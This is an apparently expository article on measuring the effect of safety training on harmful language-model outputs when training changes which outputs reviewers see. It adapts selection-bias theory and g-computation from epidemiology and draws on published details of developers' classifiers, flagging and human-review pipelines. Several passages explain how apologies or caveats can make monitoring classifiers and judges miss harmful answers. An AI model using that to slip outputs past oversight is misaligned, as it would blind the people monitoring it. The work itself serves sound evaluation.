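# Estimating the effect of safety training on harmful outputs when the training changes which outputs are reviewed

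## How outputs reach human reviewers

Safety training is additional training that a developer gives a language model so that it produces fewer harmful outputs, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement of suicide. To learn whether the training worked on real traffic, the developer has to compare the share of outputs that were harmful before and after it. But a widely used model produces far more outputs than people can read, so developers judge harm mainly from the small share that is reviewed, and the training changes which outputs those are. If reviewers find less harm after the training, the model may have become safer, or the reviewers may have seen a different set of outputs.

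Epidemiologists face this problem in trials where the treatment affects who stays under observation. *Constructing g-computation estimators* (Zivich and Lu, 2025) adapts a standard method, g-computation, to correct for it. The paper deals with medical studies and has no examples from AI. The method applies to model outputs only to the extent that an output nobody reviews resembles a patient who drops out of a trial.

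Developers publish before-and-after claims of this kind. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health, and it based part of that estimate on production traffic. The announcement does not describe how OpenAI picked the production conversations it graded, and the estimated reduction could depend on that choice.

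### From answer to review

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a prompt that is a useful example to trace through a review pipeline. A user asks for the electrical details needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The user might be preparing a fireworks display or planning something harmful, and nothing in the prompt shows which. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full, with calculations and a list of parts.

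Automated systems score an exchange while it happens or soon after. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation. Some safeguards, including the "constitutional classifiers" that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples, monitor the model's answers as well as the users' prompts, so the score depends partly on what the model wrote. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page on its most capable systems, states that real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, even when a customer has arranged for Anthropic to store no data. A classifier can also trigger extra instructions that steer the answer, or stop the answer altogether, and the output to count is then the one the user received.

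A high score from automated detection can lead to a flag, and users can also report content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists both routes and adds that staff may review flagged content. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained personnel assess the flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, and then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the account. A person might therefore read the answer about the pyrotechnic charge because of something the same user typed a week later.

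When Microsoft's systems detect signs of abuse in a customer's use of the models it sells through its Foundry service, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. By default, other AI models review the sample. People review it when the automated review does not meet Microsoft's confidence thresholds in complex cases, or when no automated review is available. They can open only material that the monitoring system has already flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern.

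Privacy rules further limit which outputs people review. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises business customers who previously had it store nothing that, by default, no staff can read their retained conversations. Human review happens only through a controlled access path, for example after an automated flag. On consumer plans, Anthropic allows staff access when a user shares a conversation as feedback or when enforcing the usage policy requires it. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic system in which a model summarises individual interactions, then summarises the summaries, and sorts the results into tiers of harm that determine what people look at. They built it partly because having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at scale.

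Some human review goes beyond policing flagged chats. Google, for example, tells users of its Gemini apps that human reviewers see some of the data it collects, for purposes that include improving services and measuring performance. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another exception, in which automated flags go straight to the business customer, whose own staff examine them. The developer may then never learn what they concluded.

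Most outputs that reach a reviewer do so because something about them, or about the conversation around them, looked suspicious. The harm rate among reviewed outputs can therefore differ greatly from the rate in all traffic. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 99% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A team that reads every flagged output finds harm in about one of every hundred, nearly a hundred times the rate in all traffic. Rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases.

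### Why safety training changes the routing

Given the same pyrotechnics prompt, GPT-5 declined to supply the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for vendors. OpenAI had trained it using a method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion. Older safety training taught a model either to comply or to refuse. Safe-completion multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so the model gets a high reward only for an answer that follows the policy and is still useful. When a full answer would break the policy, the training favours general information or a refusal with alternatives.

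GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, so comparing their answers does not isolate its effect. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two models that differed only in the method of safety training. They found that the safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous prompts like this one and about equally safe on the rest. Because both models had received some safety training, this experiment compares two methods rather than a model before and after safety training.

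Models word their refusals in different ways. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of the refusals it studied gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Three of the older models mostly refused without giving a reason, and GPT-4o did so in 92% of its refusals.

Automated judges can be sensitive to such differences even when the substance stays the same. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave eleven language models pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology at the start of one, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but most of the judges favoured the answer with the apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost every time. One judge, Command R, clearly favoured the answer without it. In a more realistic test with answers from two different models, adding the apology changed the win rate by as much as 15 percentage points, while making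 an answer longer had little effect. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and they compared pairs, whereas a monitoring classifier scores one exchange at a time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current pipelines. The mechanism plausibly carries over, because safety training makes apologies and caveats more common, and a classifier that has learned to associate them with safety will pass more of the outputs that contain them, including harmful ones.

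Users also respond to the style of an output. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants rate answers to sensitive requests while playing an innocent or a malicious role. General information without actionable detail drew less than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal, and the participant's assigned motive made almost no difference. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, an experiment with 599 participants, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people were less satisfied with a refusal than with a wrong answer, even though they recognised the wrong answers as less accurate. Explaining the refusal helped only when refusals were rare. The refusals in this second study concerned missing knowledge, not safety, and neither study counted reports to a developer. But if annoyed users report more, a version that refuses bluntly will have more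 harmless outputs reviewed than one that refuses gently.

### Notation

Zivich and Lu illustrate the problem with a vaccine trial example from Breskin, Cole and Hudgens. The vaccine often causes pain at the injection site, and this pain affects who stays until the end of the trial. People in poor health are more prone to both the pain and the disease. The same notation can be used for model outputs with little change. An output here means one response to one prompt in its context.

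| Symbol | Name | Meaning for a model output | Counterpart in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version | 0 for the model before safety training, 1 for the model after it | Placebo or vaccine |
| Y | Harm | 1 if the output is harmful, 0 if not; known only for reviewed outputs | Disease at one year |
| S | Review | 1 if a reviewer has labelled the output, 0 if not | Completing follow-up |
| X | Signal | What the system records about every output after the model produces it, and what decides the chance of review | Pain at the injection site |
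| U | Hidden cause | An unrecorded influence on both signal and harm | Poor overall health |
| Z | Prompt features | Facts fixed before the model answers, such as topic, product or type of user | None here; smoking status in a second example, on antidepressants and lung cancer |

In the pyrotechnics case, X might consist of the classifier's score and whether the user reported the answer, and U might be the user's real intent. Someone who means to hurt people tends to press for operational detail, which raises both the score and the chance of a harmful answer. Both the version and U therefore affect X, which makes X a collider.

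X and Y are easy to confuse when a language model reviews the outputs. The model's verdict counts as Y only if the developer accepts it as the final label under the policy. Otherwise, it is part of the signal.

### The effect to estimate

The harmful-output rate is the share of all outputs, reviewed or not, that a stated policy counts as harmful. The same behaviour gives different rates depending on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users. The policy can also change. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's older rule on wrongdoing was based on whether the prompt was a request for advice or instructions, while the newer one is based on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A fair comparison of two versions of a model needs one policy for both.

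Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what the training caused. Each prompt has two. Y⁰ is the harm status of the output the old version would give, and Y¹ is the harm status of the output the new version would give. Only one of them is realized, because only one version answers the prompt. Language models choose words partly at random, so each potential outcome refers to the output that the version would have produced on that occasion. The signal also has potential values, X⁰ and X¹, as does the review, S⁰ and S¹, because the same prompt might lead to a flag under one version but not the other.

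The whole-traffic effect is the change in the harmful-output rate if the new version answered all traffic instead of the old one:

ψ = E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰]

E is the average over all prompts, which for a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the share of ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 prompts, 10 lead to harm under both versions, 30 only under the old version and 5 only under the new. The old rate is 40 in 10,000 and the new rate is 15 in 10,000, so the effect is a fall of 25 in 10,000, or 0.25 percentage points. The prompts that lead to harm under both versions cancel out, leaving the 30 harmful outputs the training averted minus the 5 it introduced.

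Nobody can sort real prompts into those groups, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the two averages. If each prompt is assigned to a version at random, the two sets of prompts differ only by chance, both in their topics and in the hidden intentions behind them. The average of Y¹ over all prompts then equals, apart from chance error, the average of Y¹ over the prompts that the new version answered. For those prompts, Y¹ is the harm status of the output the user received, which epidemiologists call causal consistency. In symbols, E[Y¹] = E[Y | A = 1], and likewise for the old version. Randomisation is cleanest with single prompts, because once a user has read an answer, their next prompt may depend on which version wrote it.

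If every output had a label, the analyst could simply subtract one version's rate of harmful outputs from the other's. Random assignment balances the prompts between versions, but not the review, which happens after the model answers and depends on the answer. In g-computation, the analyst handles the missing labels by fitting a statistical model of harm to the reviewed outputs, using it to predict harm for all outputs, reviewed or not, and averaging the predictions under each version. Zivich and Lu's adaptation changes which outputs are included in each average.

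## Why comparing reviewed outputs gives the wrong answer

The difference between two versions' harm rates, calculated from the outputs that reviewers labelled, can be a badly wrong estimate of the training's effect, in either direction, if the signal determines which outputs reach review. This can happen even when the developer assigned prompts to versions at random.

### How review links the version to the user's intent

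In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The diagram for model outputs has five arrows:

- A → X: the version affects the signal, for example by adding apologies.
- U → X: the user's real intent affects the signal.
- X → S: the signal decides the chance of review.
- U → Y: intent also affects harm.
- A → Y: the version affects harm. This is the arrow the developer wants to measure.

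When versions are assigned at random, no arrow points into A. Version and intent are therefore unrelated across all traffic, but they are related among the outputs that reach review.

Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, explain why with an example from heart disease. Suppose that a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the population. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must have caused their disease. The two causes also become linked if researchers select people on a consequence of the disease, such as taking a drug prescribed for it. Review is a consequence of the signal in the same way, so selecting reviewed outputs links the signal's two causes, version and intent. Intent also affects harm, so the version becomes associated with harm for a reason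 other than the training's effect on harm.

One of Hernán and colleagues' diagrams has the same shape as the one for model outputs. It shows a study of HIV patients in which symptoms depend on both treatment and the patient's underlying loss of immunity, which nobody measures. Symptoms make patients drop out, and loss of immunity also raises the risk of AIDS. They conclude that randomised trials are not free of this bias, because people drop out after randomisation.

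An example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of them from malicious users. The training has no effect on harm. Under both versions, 20% of the answers to malicious users are harmful and all other answers are harmless, so the harmful-output rate is 2%. Reviewers read every output that a classifier flags or a user reports, and no others. For both versions, they read half of the harmful answers to malicious users and half of the harmless ones. The old version's blunt refusals annoy innocent users, and reviewers read 10% of its answers to them. The new version refuses more gently, and reviewers read only 2% of its answers to innocent users.

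| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed answers to malicious users | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewed answers to innocent users | 900 | 180 |
| Harmful answers among those reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Harm rate among reviewed outputs | 7.1% | 14.7% |
| Harm rate in all traffic | 2% | 2% |

The training's only effect was to remove harmless outputs from the review queue. This raised malicious users' share of the reviewed outputs from 36% for the old version to 74% for the new one. A developer who looked only at reviewed outputs would wrongly conclude that the training had doubled the harm.

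The error can also make the training look more effective than it is. Suppose instead that the new version is as blunt as the old one but adds caveats that cause the classifier to miss more of its answers, so that only a quarter of its answers to malicious users reach review. Reviewers then find 50 harmful outputs among 1,150, a rate of 4.3%. The training appears to have cut harm by 39%, although it has again changed only which outputs are reviewed.

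Comparing outputs that have the same signal does not solve the problem, because all the reviewed outputs in this example already share one signal value, "flagged or reported". Reviewing more flagged outputs does not help either. As Hernán and colleagues point out, a larger sample shrinks associations that arise by chance but not those that arise from the causal structure. With ten times as many outputs, the developer would get the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error.

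The false effect would disappear if the training cut the chance of review by the same proportion for malicious and innocent users, since the mix of users in the queue would stay the same. But the developer cannot check this from the data, because nobody records users' intent.

### Three effects a developer might mean

"The effect of the training" could mean several quantities. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) distinguishes three for studies in which researchers see outcomes only for a selected group. It pays particular attention to treatments that change who is in the group. Earlier work had underexplored this case, according to *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature* (Lu, Howe and colleagues, 2025).

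Applied to model outputs, their effect in the whole population is the whole-traffic effect, ψ = E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰].

The effect in the units actually selected concerns the prompts whose outputs really did reach review, whichever version answered them. It is the difference in harm if the new version, rather than the old, had answered all of those prompts:

E[Y¹ | S = 1] − E[Y⁰ | S = 1]

The net treatment difference compares the outputs that would reach review if the new version answered everything with the outputs that would reach review if the old version did:

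E[Y¹ | S¹ = 1] − E[Y⁰ | S⁰ = 1]

The last two formulas look alike, but S = 1 defines one set of prompts, while S¹ = 1 and S⁰ = 1 can define two different sets. All three formulas also work within groups of prompts with the same features Z.

We can see how far apart the three can be by returning to the blunt and gentle versions. Suppose the training now works, halving the share of harmful answers to malicious users from 20% to 10%, and review works as it did in the table.

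- The harmful-output rate falls from 2% to 1%, so the whole-traffic effect is −1.0 percentage points.
- Of the 2,080 outputs that reached review, 1,000 were answers to malicious users. The training lowers the chance of harm by 10 points for those prompts and by nothing for the rest. The effect in the outputs actually reviewed is therefore −4.8 points.
- Reviewers find harm in 100 of 1,400 outputs from the old version (7.14%) and in 50 of 680 from the new one (7.35%). The net treatment difference is +0.2 points.

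So the training halved the harm, and reviewers saw a slight increase.

The set of reviewed prompts changes with the version, so the net treatment difference is not a causal effect on a fixed set of prompts. Mathur and Shpitser give the example of a company that offers flexible hours and wants to know whether its staff take fewer sick days as a result. Some employees with chronic illnesses stay only because of the programme. They take more sick days than average, so the average among current staff could rise even if the programme made every employee healthier.

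The company may still want that number, since it has to plan for the workforce it will actually have. A developer could likewise use the net treatment difference to work out how much of the review queue will be harmful after a release when deciding how many reviewers to hire. But the difference does not show whether users receive fewer harmful answers.

Mathur and Shpitser also describe a fourth quantity, the effect of the treatment if everyone were forced into the selected group. For the company, that would mean preventing anyone from leaving, a separate policy that might itself affect sick days. The quantity is less strange for model outputs, because reading an answer after the user has received it does not change the answer. The effect with every output reviewed is therefore the whole-traffic effect.

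### Where the bias comes from

What the developer can calculate directly is the difference in harm rates between the reviewed outputs of the two versions:

E[Y | A = 1, S = 1] − E[Y | A = 0, S = 1]

Mathur and Shpitser split the gap between this observed difference and the whole-traffic effect into two parts. Internal bias is the observed difference minus the net treatment difference. Net-external bias is the net treatment difference minus the whole-traffic effect. The two add up to the total bias, and a separate condition rules out each of them. In the notation for model outputs, with ⫫ meaning "is independent of", the conditions are:

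- C1: Yᵃ ⫫ A, given Sᵃ and Z. This rules out internal bias.
- C2: Yᵃ ⫫ Sᵃ, given Z. This rules out net-external bias.

C1 requires that, among prompts whose outputs would reach review under version a, those that version a really answered are no more or less prone to harm than the others. Random assignment guarantees this. For the new version, the steps are:

E[Y | A = 1, S = 1] = E[Y¹ | A = 1, S¹ = 1] = E[Y¹ | S¹ = 1]

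The first equality follows from causal consistency. The second holds because the prompts the new version answered were chosen at random. The same argument works for the old version. So under random assignment, the observed difference equals the net treatment difference apart from chance error, and internal bias is zero.

C1 can fail when users choose their own version. Mathur and Shpitser give the example of a COVID-19 vaccination study that has data only on people who chose to get tested. Cautious people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to get tested, while contact with a sick person makes both testing and infection more likely. Among people who got tested, vaccination then becomes linked to contact with a sick person, even if the vaccine doesn't affect who gets tested. Something similar could happen if a developer offered a new model to users who opted in, and those users were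 also more willing to report bad answers.

C2 requires that, among prompts with the same features, whether an output would reach review is unrelated to whether it is harmful. C2 fails in the diagram for model outputs because intent affects both the signal and harm. It can also fail without a hidden cause, because a classifier that reads the answer may react to the harmful content itself. Any classifier that is good at finding harmful outputs violates C2 unless the prompt features alone account for what it finds.

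Under random assignment, only C2 remains in doubt. If C2 held, the observed difference would equal all three effects. Adjusting for Z could make C2 hold if the features in Z captured everything that links review to harm. The developer cannot simply add the signal to Z, because Mathur and Shpitser's rules apply only to features that the treatment does not affect, and the version affects the signal.

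The bias here comes from selecting on a consequence of a collider, which Hernán and colleagues describe as selecting on a common effect. In Mathur and Shpitser's scheme, it counts as net-external bias, and the internal bias is zero. Their diagram splits the treatment into two nodes. For model outputs, one node would be the version that actually answered, and the other the version imagined answering every prompt. The arrow to the signal starts at the imagined version. Because that version is the same for every prompt, it cannot be associated with intent, and no open path leads from the actual version to harm. The path between review and harm remains open, which violates C2.

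An older classification divides the same total differently. In 2022, Lu, Cole and colleagues had proposed two types of selection bias, both defined by the effect in the selected group. As Mathur and Shpitser describe them, type 1 is the gap between the observed difference and the true effect in that group. Type 2 is the gap between the effect in that group and the effect in the whole population. In the example where the training halves the harm, both schemes explain the same total error of 1.2 percentage points:

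| Scheme | Bias within the selected group | Bias from the group to all traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and Shpitser | Internal: 0 | Net-external: +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Lu, Cole and colleagues | Type 1: +5.0 | Type 2: −3.8 | +1.2 |

The two schemes agree when the treatment does not affect selection. When it does, "the selected group" can mean either the people actually selected or those who would be selected under a given treatment, and Mathur and Shpitser complain that earlier authors often did not specify which they meant. This ambiguity affects how people use the labels. Zivich and Lu call the bias in their vaccine example type 2 because of an open path between Sᵃ and Yᵃ. C2 forbids that path, so their "type 2" matches net-external bias, whereas the arithmetic in the table shows both types in a comparison with the same structure.

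For a developer, Mathur and Shpitser's split is more useful. It separates a problem that random assignment solves from one that it leaves untouched.

### Tests built from an old model's failures

Developers also compare versions on fixed sets of prompts, which avoids the problem of a review queue that changes between versions. But choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them introduces a separate bias.

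Suppose an old model gives a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts 20% of the time. A developer runs every prompt once and uses the 200 or so that produced a harmful answer as a test set. If the developer runs the same model on those prompts again, it gives a harmful answer to about 40. The number of harmful answers has fallen by 80% even though the model hasn't changed, because every prompt was equally risky and the developer kept only those that happened to produce a harmful answer the first time.

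Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it more than a century ago, after finding that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than they are. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake it for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group.

The size of the apparent improvement depends on how much the failure probability varies between prompts. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, the expected failure rate when the unchanged model answers the kept prompts again is the average of pᵢ² divided by the average of pᵢ. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts always fail and the other 900 fail one time in nine. The first run again leaves about 200 prompts, but the model fails on only about 111 of them in the second run, an apparent improvement of 44%. If every prompt either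 always failed or never did, there would be no apparent improvement.

Real models fall between these extremes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely next word, 5% to 12% of prompts got different verdicts across five runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

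Most prompts in the experiment were stable, so regression to the mean would be weaker than in the example where every prompt is equally risky. But Larsen also found that prompts with higher compliance rates tended to be less stable, so a test built from failures would include many of the unstable prompts. The experiment did not include larger models, which may be more stable.

The same effect can appear in tests of knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Before accepting a question, the organisers tried it on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Models still scored above zero on the finished test, which Phan and colleagues attribute to noise in how models produce answers.

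The simplest remedy is to rerun the old model on the finished test and ignore the original failures that led to the prompts being included. In the example, the unchanged model would then score 20% both times, and the false improvement would disappear. Because both versions would answer the same prompts, the comparison would also be causal, unlike the net treatment difference, but it would apply only to those prompts.

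That limit matters because a test built from the old version's failures cannot include prompts on which only the new version fails. In the earlier set of 10,000 prompts, 10 lead to harm under both versions, 30 only under the old one and 5 only under the new one. A test of the old version's 40 failures would show harmful outputs falling by 75%, from 40 to 10, and rerunning it would not add the 5 missing prompts. In the full set, harmful outputs fall by 62.5%, from 40 to 15.

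Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a similar bias in tests of language understanding. They chose one model as the "adversary", removed the examples that were easy for it, and scored a range of models on the rest, repeating this with 18 adversaries. Stronger adversaries generally produced tests that were harder for all the models. But scores fell most for models built on the same base as the adversary, and the ranking of models depended on which adversary was used. The filter also tended to keep examples whose labels human annotators disagreed about. A safety test built this way might likewise depend heavily on borderline outputs.

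These models were from 2021 and earlier, and none of the tests concerned safety. The versions of a model before and after safety training usually share a base model, so the new version may have some of the old one's disadvantage. That would make comparing them less lopsided than comparing unrelated models. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of what a model can do, and treats comparisons between models as a largely separate question.

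### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI's GPT-5 update, announced in October 2025, shows how different samples can give different estimates of the same update's effect. For each area of concern, OpenAI published an estimate of how much undesired responses fell in actual use, scores on an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and a comparison by clinicians. The test scores are the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policy, so the table also shows how much the share that failed to comply fell.

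| Area | Fall in use | Test score, old → new GPT-5 | Fall in test failures | Fall found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians' figures are not directly comparable with the others, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other columns compare it with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The clinicians also judged smaller sets of responses, between 507 and 677 in each area.

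The gap between the test and real use is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company built its tests around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Selecting cases this way raises a worry about regression to the mean. But the addendum also states that OpenAI ran the August model retrospectively on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, which did not exist when that model launched. The old score of 27% therefore came from running the model on the finished test, not from counting the failures that had inspired it, so the simple illusion in the 1,000-prompt example does not explain the rise to 92%.

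The prompts could still overrepresent the old model's particular weaknesses, which would make the improvement look larger than it is elsewhere. We can't tell from the figures whether this happened. The training may really have helped more in the hardest conversations, and the test may have used stricter criteria. The improvement also wasn't always larger on the test. For self-harm, failures fell slightly less on the test than in OpenAI's estimate for real use. On two other self-harm tests in the addendum, failures fell by 47% and 44%.

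The estimates from real use have problems too. The 65% fall for psychosis and mania covers "challenging" conversations, not all traffic. If OpenAI found these conversations partly by looking at the model's replies, or at what users wrote after reading them, the update could have changed which conversations counted as challenging. The estimate would then be closer to a net treatment difference than to an effect on a fixed set of conversations. The self-harm figure includes the effect of additional safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the improved model, so it does not measure the effect of the training alone. OpenAI published the falls as percentages without the starting rates, so readers cannot calculate how many percentage points the update took off the harmful-output rate.

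## The adapted g-computation, step by step

### A vaccine that causes pain

Zivich and Lu took their vaccine example from a 2018 letter by Breskin, Cole and Hudgens, which includes a simulation simple enough to check by hand. As before, pain at the injection site affects who drops out, and unmeasured poor health makes both the pain and the disease more likely.

In the simulation, 30% of people are in poor health. A healthy person has a 20% chance of pain after the placebo and a 60% chance after the vaccine, and poor health adds 30 percentage points to either figure. People with pain have a 90% chance of dropping out, and everyone else has a 10% chance. A healthy person on the placebo has a 30% risk of disease. Poor health raises the risk by 50 points and the vaccine lowers it by 20, so the vaccine's true effect on risk is −0.20.

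Breskin and colleagues simulated a million people and treated the outcomes of those who dropped out as unknown. Comparing the people who finished the trial gave an effect of −0.24. Adjusting for pain, by making this comparison separately among people with pain and people without it, gave −0.26, which is further from the truth. A calculation called the g-formula gave −0.20.

The probabilities in the simulation imply the following results for every 1,000 people in each group.

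| | Placebo | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| People with pain | 290 | 690 |
| People with pain who finish the trial | 29 | 69 |
| Share of people with pain who are in poor health | 52% | 39% |
| Risk of disease for people with pain | 55.9% | 29.6% |
| People without pain | 710 | 310 |
| People without pain who finish the trial | 639 | 279 |
| Share of people without pain who are in poor health | 21% | 10% |
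| Risk of disease for people without pain | 40.6% | 14.8% |

A placebo injection rarely hurts a healthy person, so pain after a placebo is a stronger sign of poor health than pain after the vaccine. Most people who get the vaccine feel pain, so those who don't are unusually healthy. Among people with the same pain status, the vaccine group is therefore healthier than the placebo group, and comparing the two groups makes the vaccine look better than it is.

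The risks in the table are still useful. In this simulation, dropping out depends only on pain, so the 29 people who had pain after the placebo and stayed have the same average risk as the 261 who had pain and left. The g-formula weights the risks in each group by how common pain was in that group, counting everyone who started the trial:

- Placebo: 0.29 × 55.9% + 0.71 × 40.6% = 45%
- Vaccine: 0.69 × 29.6% + 0.31 × 14.8% = 25%

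The difference is the true 20 points. The imbalance in health is gone because 30% of the people in each group as a whole are in poor health.

The g-formula comes from Robins (1986), *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, which is about workers exposed to hazardous substances. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. If earlier exposure also affects who leaves, standard analyses can underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for leaving work. Robins reanalysed data on copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found an increase in deaths, overall and from lung cancer, that standard methods had missed.

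### The derivation

With S = 1 for people who finished the trial, the formula for group a is:

E[Yᵃ] = E[ E(Y | A = a, X, S = 1) | A = a ]

The inner average is the risk of disease among people in group a who had a given level of pain and finished the trial. The outer average runs over the pain levels of everyone in group a, including those who dropped out. Zivich and Lu prove the formula in four steps.

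1. E[Yᵃ] = E[Yᵃ | A = a]. Random assignment ensures this, as long as everyone could have joined either group.
2. E[Yᵃ | A = a] = E[ E(Yᵃ | A = a, Xᵃ) | A = a ]. Averaging the risk at each pain level, and then averaging those averages in proportion to how common each level is, gives the overall risk. This is the law of iterated expectations, and it needs no assumption about the trial.
3. E[ E(Yᵃ | A = a, Xᵃ) | A = a ] = E[ E(Yᵃ | A = a, Xᵃ, Sᵃ = 1) | A = a ]. The inner average now covers only people who finish. This step needs selection exchangeability: among people in the same group with the same pain, finishing is unrelated to disease. It also needs positivity, which means that people at every pain level in the group have some chance of finishing.
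4. E[ E(Yᵃ | A = a, Xᵃ, Sᵃ = 1) | A = a ] = E[ E(Y | A = a, X, S = 1) | A = a ]. Causal consistency allows the recorded pain, completion and disease to replace their potential values under treatment a.

The final expression contains only recorded quantities, so nobody has to measure or model the hidden cause U, which is people's health. It holds however strongly health affects pain and disease, provided that health affects dropping out only through pain.

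### A dispute over diagrams

Breskin and colleagues used their example to promote a type of causal diagram called a single-world intervention graph. Like Mathur and Shpitser's diagram, it has separate nodes for the treatment a person actually received and the treatment a that we imagine everyone receiving. Every variable that a influences is replaced by its potential outcome under a, so the graph contains Xᵃ, Sᵃ and Yᵃ. It shows that holding Xᵃ fixed separates Sᵃ from Yᵃ without opening a path between the treatment actually received and Yᵃ.

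Cinelli and Pearl (2018), in *On the utility of causal diagrams in modeling attrition*, used the same trial to argue that an ordinary causal diagram is enough. They write E[Y | do(A = a)] for the average outcome if researchers gave everyone treatment a. Their derivation has three lines, where Breskin and colleagues had needed five:

E[Y | do(A = a)] = E[Y | A = a]

= Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] Pr(X = x | A = a)

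= Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, S = 1] Pr(X = x | A = a)

The first line follows from randomisation, and the second from splitting people by pain level. The third holds because every path between disease and completion in the diagram passes through the treatment or pain, and holding both fixed blocks those paths.

Breskin and colleagues replied that the two sides start from different quantities. If E[Y | do(A = a)] means the same as E[Yᵃ], the first line is about a potential outcome that doesn't appear in an ordinary diagram. They argued that justifying that line takes knowledge from outside the diagram. They acknowledged that the shorter derivation was simple but found that working with potential outcomes improved their intuition.

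Both derivations rely on the same facts about the trial and lead to the same formula, so a developer would get the same estimate from either. Cinelli and Pearl's other suggestion is more useful for model outputs. They proposed treating the trial as a missing-data problem, with a diagram that shows which variable has missing values. This closely matches the review queue, because the developer knows the version and signal of every output and lacks only some of the harm labels. Statisticians are still discussing how these diagrams relate to single-world intervention graphs, as in the exchange with Levis and Kennedy in *Response to Discussions of “Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models”* (2025).

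### Why standard g-computation fails

Standard g-computation uses a formula that differs only in its outer average:

E[Yᵃ] = E[ E(Y | A = a, X, S = 1) ]

Here the outer average runs over everyone in both groups of the trial. This works if the treatment cannot change X, as with age at the start. Random assignment then makes the distribution of X the same in both groups, apart from chance, and the standard and adapted formulas give the same result.

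The proof of the standard formula splits everyone by X first and then restricts each part to people in group a. This restriction is valid only if people with the same X are equally prone to disease in both groups. That is false when X is pain. In the table, among people with pain, 52% of the placebo group and 39% of the vaccine group are in poor health. The adapted derivation avoids the problem by using random assignment before splitting people by pain.

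In the vaccine example, 49% of all participants had pain. Standard g-computation would apply that share to both groups, which gives a risk of 48.1% under placebo and 22.1% under the vaccine. The estimated effect would be −0.26, the same as from comparing the groups within pain levels. Standard g-computation overstates the risk under placebo because it gives too much weight to the placebo recipients who had pain, many of whom were in poor health. It understates the risk under the vaccine because it gives too little weight to the vaccine recipients who had pain.

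### Fitting the model

With two pain levels, an analyst can read the risks off a table. If X is a pain score with many possible values, few people share each one, and the analyst needs a statistical model to fill in the risks. Zivich and Lu's procedure is:

1. Fit a model of disease given treatment and pain, using only the people who finished.
2. Use the model to predict everyone's risk under each treatment, including the risk of people who dropped out.
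3. Average the predictions under the vaccine over the people who got the vaccine, and the predictions under the placebo over the people who got the placebo.
4. Subtract the placebo average from the vaccine average.

Standard g-computation differs only in step 3, where it averages both sets of predictions over everybody.

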